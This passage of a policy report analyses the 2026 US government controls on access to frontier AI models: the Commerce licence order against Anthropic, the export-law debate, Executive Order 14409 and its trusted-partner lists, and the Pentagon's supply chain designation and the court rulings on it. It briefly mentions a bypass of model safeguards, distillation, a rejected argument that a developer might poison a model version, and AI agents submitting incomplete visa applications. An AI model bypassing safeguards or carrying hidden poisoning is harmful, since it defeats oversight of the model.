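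Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A provider with such controls could obey an order like this one without cutting off citizens, but it would have to ask every user for proof of citizenship or residence.

### Is access an export?

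Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China, often as a forerunner to broader public rules. The order against Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world rather than particular customers.

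Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules made under that act, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating an AI model as an item under these laws is novel, as is treating access to one as an export.

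The order can stand only if the regulations cover the model. They cover "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use some other controlled item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identified that other item. The Biden administration had written a rule that put certain model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, which might describe a product with as many users as Fable 5. But that defence is hard to reconcile with the critics' main argument that users never receive the model itself, since that would mean Anthropic has hardly disseminated it.

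The main argument is over whether letting someone use Fable 5 counts as releasing the model to them. A deemed export requires the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, and it counts as an export to that person's home country. Fable 5 users receive answers to their prompts but never see the weights, the architecture or the source code.

Commerce's past statements suggest that giving someone remote access to a model is not an export. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that letting someone use software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that theoretical or potential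 access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau may change its interpretation, but a private letter to one company does not notify everyone else of the change.

The regulations also exclude object code from deemed exports. Programmers write human-readable source code, which software tools turn into object code for computers to run. An American company may therefore give a finished program to a foreign employee in the United States without making a deemed export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct something like the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues by analogy that access to a hosted model should not count as a release just because a user could copy the model's abilities from its answers. The exclusion applies inside the United States, so it helps the Indian engineer in Seattle more than a customer in Seoul.

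Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would give Commerce power over foreign remote access to controlled American technology, and Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that Commerce does not have that power yet. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, and this one was still pending when the firm wrote.

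A court might object to the order's reach even if it accepted that access counts as an export. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to require licences for a much wider group that includes Canadians and Koreans. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. Commerce could answer that a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would be easy to evade, because an online account can change hands in seconds, but this would not show that the regulation permits a broader rule.

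### The best case for Commerce

The most direct reply to the claim that users receive nothing of the model is that they can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this to its models. Commerce could therefore argue that access slowly hands over part of the technology.

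The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a parallel to object code. The parallel is good but imperfect, because the 2016 rule did not count theoretical access, while Anthropic says distillation has already happened. But distillation takes a massive number of queries, so it is a better argument for restricting bulk users than for barring one foreign engineer who wants help with a program.

Commerce also had good reason to worry about military use. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal theory but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for concern about how foreign military intelligence might use such models. The evidence supports the finding of risk that section 744.22(b) requires, more strongly for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5 with its safeguards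 working, but it does not help establish whether access is an export.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a way for Commerce to avoid that difficulty on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He proposed that the controlled technology might be the model's individual answers. If a piece of attack code is information necessary to develop or use a controlled hacking tool, the code itself may count as technology, and the user clearly receives it. Under this theory, Commerce would not have to show that the model itself was transferred.

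But the theory covers less than the order did. The letter required a licence for the models as a whole, and most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with hacking. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most potential technology. Rozenshtein himself thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. He wrote that to defend a total ban, Commerce would have to argue that it was a necessary precaution because Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. That argument would depend on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass.

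Commerce's legal case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay accept that the weights are probably technology, so showing them to a foreign national could be a deemed export under the ordinary rules. Yet Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have been an even weaker legal basis for the order than the one Commerce chose. The act, which underlies most American sanctions, might have suited a ban on services better because it covers transactions as well as exports. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act bars the government from controlling "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

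### The Legion LegalTech suit

One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime.

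Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the model and its answers were informational materials. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. Anthropic did not join the suit. When reporters asked about the suit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

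Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case ended without a decision, and no court is known to have ruled on whether hosted access to an AI model is an export. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour, described in FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, concerned the Pentagon's supply chain designation. Commerce did not give up the legal theory behind the order, so it could send a similar letter to another developer, and even an 18-day order can do a great deal of damage before a judge has time to hear the arguments.

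### What Anthropic and Congress asked for

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but its statement of 12 June said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thought this order failed that standard, and warned that recalling models over bypasses this narrow would halt new releases across the industry. In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had similarly proposed that the government be able to stop a frontier model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. By 30 June Anthropic was asking for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It has an interest in equal treatment, since the order had stopped its models and left rivals' models on sale.

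Such a process would need a way to decide when a bypass is serious enough to justify a recall. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. But the companies drafting the scale would lose money from a recall, which is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring.

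Four House members from both parties put more basic questions to Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who in the administration could decide to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic.

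Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could use a published control in future. The regulations have a holding category, 0Y521, in which Commerce could list the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, although a court might still have to decide whether a foreign customer who sends a prompt has received an export.

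## Executive Order 14409 and the White House list of trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a review of frontier models without requiring developers to get licences. Developers would let the government examine their most capable models, then choose with officials which outside organisations could use them before the public. By late June officials were approving users one customer at a time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework the order called for.

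### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives several agencies 60 days to build the review, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to know how its model scored.

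The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is building would be covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The stated purpose of the partners' early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no further criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for applying.

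The 30-day period in the order ends when the trusted partners get the model, and nothing in the order limits how long they may have it before everyone else. Some news reports instead described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

A draft from May would have given the government 90 days for review, but the White House abruptly shelved it, according to the Miami Herald. One leading laboratory's median interval between releases is 49 days, so its next model would typically have been ready before a 90-day review ended.

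Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but not the powers Congress has granted elsewhere. Commerce could therefore invoke export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. Insurance Journal (2026) nevertheless observed that the administration had disclaimed a licensing regime and then moved to create one.

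The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A bank that officials left off the list would need some other legal basis to sue.

Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

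### GPT-5.6 goes to approved customers first

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready before the framework existed. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that the White House had asked the company to restrict the model to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold's source said OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo on 25 June that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to The Information.

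The limited release began the next day. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. According to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement as a "short-term step" and the best path to wider availability within weeks. It also said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

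The administration cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model was released to the public the next day. The approved customers therefore had exclusive access for 13 days.

Nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen the trusted partners. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, asked in an interview with The National, "What factors are they using?" His group argues that the First Amendment protects people who develop and use AI, including their right to share and receive information.

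Developers were unsure which part of the government was in charge. Gold noted that the request to OpenAI came from the White House, while the order against Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department.

### Who decides, the White House or the developer?

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest frontier models. The story appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One person said future rollouts would require explicit government approval of the partners. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases, that companies take part voluntarily, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

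Both sides spoke anonymously, so other evidence matters more. Altman's memo supports CNBC's sources on GPT-5.6. Commerce's list of institutions for Mythos 5 also supports them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the list admitted only large American companies and agencies. Later practice looks less strict than the sources predicted. Anthropic kept running Project Glasswing until October, then replaced it with access tiers and described a joint review with the government for applicants to the least restricted tier.

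The official's reply may still be literally true, since OpenAI could have declined the request. But it leaves a rejected customer in an awkward position, because the developer can say that the government did not approve the customer, and the government can say that the developer makes the decisions.

CNBC's report also covered Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House announced on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with companies that volunteer, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Under section 2(d) of the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that teams do not get in each other's way. It also checks their findings, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute patches.

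In *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House promises to receive and patch vulnerabilities at a speed and scale "never seen before", using existing legal powers and resources. Inside Privacy (2026) reported that Gold Eagle said it had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities from various industries. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, the open-source groups and infrastructure companies involved had not been named. A working clearinghouse could relieve the volunteer maintainers overwhelmed by Glasswing's reports if it filters out duplicates and false alarms before passing anything on.

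None of these tasks involves deciding who may use a model, and section 2(d) gives the clearinghouse no power over access. The claim that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access to new models comes from a single unnamed person who spoke to CNBC. The same office could do both jobs, because coordinating scanning requires knowing who has the best tools. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concluded that the government had acquired "de facto distribution authority" over frontier AI, but that conclusion holds only if developers need approval for their partner lists.

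### The framework that the White House kept private

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. The order had directed them to design it with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when officials held a meeting about it at the White House on 4 August.

Accounts of the meeting differ. Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right if the smaller companies joined only part of the day. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays later Semafor reporting that officials had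 generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from these conversations.

The White House chose not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from sources who spoke to Axios' *Scoop*. Their description differs from the order in several places.

| | Order of 2 June | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
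| Reviewers | The NSA director designates covered models after consulting other officials | Officials from various agencies, with no single office in charge |
| Conditions during the review | Government access for up to 30 days, with unspecified safeguards | High-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government select them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

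The order does not mention closed models, so the framework's definition is narrower than the order required. An open-weight model could exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the review.

The limits on employees could be expensive for developers. Nolan takes them to mean that a company's own staff would lose some or all of their access to a model while the government evaluates it. Developers use unreleased models in their own work, so the review would interrupt that work as well as delay sales. The limits might also close a gap in earlier regulatory proposals, which often ignored what companies do with a model before releasing it.

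Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Testers then see nearly the same product customers will get, including its safeguards. But a serious problem found that late is more likely to delay the launch, because the developer has little time to fix it.

Smaller developers objected that they could not plan for rules they had not read. Semafor noted that a company outside the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would prefer closed products that looked "government-approved". Others saw a possible advantage in being outside the framework, because a developer there faces fewer obstacles while it tries to catch up.

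Organisations that wanted to become trusted partners had a similar complaint. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported widespread confusion about it. Membership has commercial value because a security company with early access can find flaws in its customers' systems weeks before an excluded competitor can. The competitor does not know what it would have to change to qualify.

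That month more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains, according to Stan. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

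The White House gave no public reason for the secrecy described in these accounts, but there are reasonable arguments for some of it. If developers knew the benchmark's questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. With a full list of partners, a foreign intelligence service would know which networks to attack to reach an unreleased model. Neither argument justifies hiding the selection criteria, because a government can publish the security standards a partner must meet without revealing the test questions or the partners' names.

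### What would a developer risk by refusing?

A developer that skips the review and releases its model to everyone breaks no rule in the order and faces no penalty under it. Developers also have ordinary reasons to cooperate. Government testers may find a dangerous weakness before customers do, and a completed review may reassure buyers. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini, who reported no threat behind that decision. A developer's cooperation therefore does not by itself prove that the government coerced it.

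Yet every developer had just seen what the government could do outside the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. If he was right, the only known refusal led to an 18-day shutdown. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI "took note" of this when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but its executives very likely considered the shutdown.

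A rough calculation shows why an unstated threat can work. OpenAI lost 13 days of open sales by complying, while Anthropic lost 18 days under the licence order. Counting only days, a developer can expect to lose fewer by refusing unless it thinks refusal is more than 72% likely (13 divided by 18) to provoke a similar order. But a developer cannot know beforehand how long an order would last. If it expects 60 days, it can expect to lose fewer by complying once the risk exceeds 22%. The calculation still understates the harm of refusing, because OpenAI could serve its approved customers while it waited, whereas Anthropic had to cut off existing users.

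A developer that sells to the government has more to lose by resisting. The Pentagon's supply chain designation of Anthropic had already shown that the administration would use its buying power against a developer that did.

For a leading American developer, the review is voluntary in law but risky to refuse. Semafor called such reviews "nominally voluntary". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further and described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" to Nolan. That description fits the release of GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for permission before opening it to the public, but it fits small developers less well because they may never build a model that officials want to review.

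### Is early access worth the delay?

OpenAI considered the arrangement acceptable for a few weeks while the administration worked out a repeatable process. Altman told his staff that it was not the company's "preferred long term model". This stance was practical for a company that wanted to sell its model soon, and it also gave OpenAI a role in developing the framework that would govern its competitors.

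Sacks objected that restrictions on access would slow American companies down. In June, he wrote of the pro-innovation policy Trump had announced a year earlier, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). When Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, Sacks called its performance "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules.

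The delay to GPT-5.6 is weak evidence for his view, since the model reached the public eight days before Kimi K3 appeared. A routine process could do more damage. A full 30-day government review followed by 13 days of partner access would take 43 days. If a developer releases a new model every 49 days, the public would get each one when its successor was almost ready. The delay would be shorter if developers did other launch work during the review, but they are advised to submit nearly finished models, so they would have less of that work left to do.

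Supporters of early access for infrastructure operators can cite Section 2(c) of the order, which instructs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools. These tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". An operator that gets a model before the public does can find and repair weaknesses before most attackers know they exist.

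How much this helps depends on how quickly operators can finish their repairs. In Anthropic's open-source scans, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, slightly longer than the 13 days that GPT-5.6's first customers had. A rural hospital may also have nobody who can run the model or check its findings. It would probably gain more if the companies that write its software got early access and had a duty to send it the patches. The published record doesn't show how many of GPT-5.6's first customers were hospitals, community banks or utilities, so outsiders can't judge how well that release served the order's stated purpose.

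Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to leaving oversight with the national security agencies. According to Nolan, she argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put a civilian agency in charge. The NSA's advice is worth seeking because it knows more than almost anyone about attacks on computer networks. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has more interest than a civilian agency would in keeping unknown flaws unrepaired. Under the order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model that can find such flaws before outside defenders receive it. The order calls for appropriate limits on what officials do with the model during that time but doesn't specify them.

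### The request about Britain's testers

In late September the administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI, Britain's testing body, while American officials reviewed the arrangement. The details of that review come from Aliyeva's *US shared secret AI tech with Britain*, a short summary of other media reports. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), a better-supported Reuters account from 12 October, relays the Telegraph's report that the administration had asked developers to stop sharing models with AISI before release and had since withdrawn the request. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

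Aliyeva adds that pressure from Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, reportedly contributed to the reversal. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. This is consistent with AISI having regained access, but it does not show whether its testers had the model before release.

This was again a request, not a published order. It affected AISI, one of the few government bodies that publish detailed measurements of frontier models' cyber abilities. American officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so if AISI had lost its access permanently, the public would have depended much more on developers' own claims about the danger. Those claims help determine who gets to use the models.

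### The Super Intelligence Force and the bills in Congress

In late September the leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, which Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. Because an intelligence chief leads it, the task force does little to answer Trahan's objection.

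The task force has 120 days, or until 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October, to review AI's risks and opportunities, examine existing laws and recommend what the government should do. Its charter calls for action against AI threats without regulation that would stifle innovation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The conservative site RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the task force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in "model control and accountability". The last topic could include who gets access to a model, but the task force has not said so.

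Clayton's public comments have mostly concerned accidents. The task force told developers to report incidents involving their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting after Anthropic's AI agents submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

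On 3 December members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These measures could reveal whether a developer keeps its models under control. The reported commitments do not cover how trusted partners are selected, and by early December no official criteria or list of partners was publicly known.

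Congress had not passed a law on the matter either. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three pending proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and all would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising the administration's current approach. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with support from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

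Any of these bills would give the government a clearer legal basis for stopping a release. A developer could then point to a statute when it refused an informal request, and officials would have to act under a law that courts can interpret. But a power to block a model does not determine which bank or hospital should get it early, and Hashim and colleagues describe no rules for that choice. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, officials and developers could keep choosing early users by private agreement until the middle of 2028.

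## The Pentagon, the NSA and civilian agencies: who in government may use Anthropic's models

The White House had not settled which federal agencies could use the newest models, even as it was deciding which companies could. The Defense Department banned Anthropic's products in March 2026, just after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using them. By April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway. CISA, a civilian agency, did not get full access until June.

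### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) suggest that the relationship went well. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

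Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public. The Pentagon could use the models for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce these limits by technical means, so it relied on the Pentagon to honour the contract.

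The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause permitting "all lawful uses" in place of Anthropic's restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

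Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justified the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. For the limit on surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

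The Pentagon mainly objected to Anthropic deciding how the military could use its models. Hegseth told the company on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic saying in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A commander may not have time for that call during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

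Anthropic's reliability argument is stronger than its surveillance argument, because a developer knows a lot about how its model fails and the Pentagon could have answered with test results. On surveillance, Anthropic wanted to use a contract to fill a gap in the law, which is normally Congress's job. But a company may decline work it thinks is wrong, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

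### From a deadline to a ban

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also said he might do the opposite and use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

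Trump announced on social media at 3:47 pm on the Friday, before the deadline, that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar agencies. Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later, directing his department to make the designation and forbidding any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between its military customers and its stake in Anthropic.

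Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received his notices the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The negotiations had continued. On 2 March Michael had written the four-page memo that justified the designation, in which he called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

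### What each designation bars

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. One is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress wrote in 2010 because it feared foreign suppliers might slip malicious or counterfeit parts into military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), whose section 4713 lets an agency exclude a risky supplier. Lawfare notes that FASCSA can support a ban across all federal contracts, but Hegseth applied it only to his department's systems and contractors' work on them. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025.

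| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What Hegseth's designation covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces and weapons | Pentagon information systems generally |
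| What it barred contractors from doing | Supplying Anthropic's products for those systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Using Anthropic's products in performing Pentagon contracts |
| Result in court | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

The Justice Department described the section 3252 designation narrowly in court. A military contractor could still use Claude for commercial work, for other agencies, and even as a general tool for writing Pentagon software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

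The FASCSA exclusion is harder for contractors to interpret. It applies to any use "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Some contractors may stop using Claude entirely to be safe. A member of Project Glasswing could be similarly unsure if it used Mythos to repair software it also sells to the Pentagon.

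### The California court finds retaliation

Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. It challenged its exclusion under FASCSA in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under FASCSA can petition that court within 60 days. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders before Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California.

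Lin suspended all three on 26 March while the case continued. The suspension took effect after seven days and did not require the Pentagon to use Claude (Lin, 2026). In her final ruling on 27 August, she decided most of Anthropic's claims in its favour.

She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The law targets covert acts such as hidden code, while Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. The government had first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. It dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it has no access to models once the Pentagon has deployed them. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version and decide when to deploy it, and many other software suppliers could try the same thing.

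Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military suppliers stop all business with Anthropic.

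Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. Her strongest evidence was Michael's memo, which gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president.

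Lin also held that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they ordered an end to their use of Claude: the departments of the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Any of them may still stop using Claude for lawful reasons.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

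The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than avoiding judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

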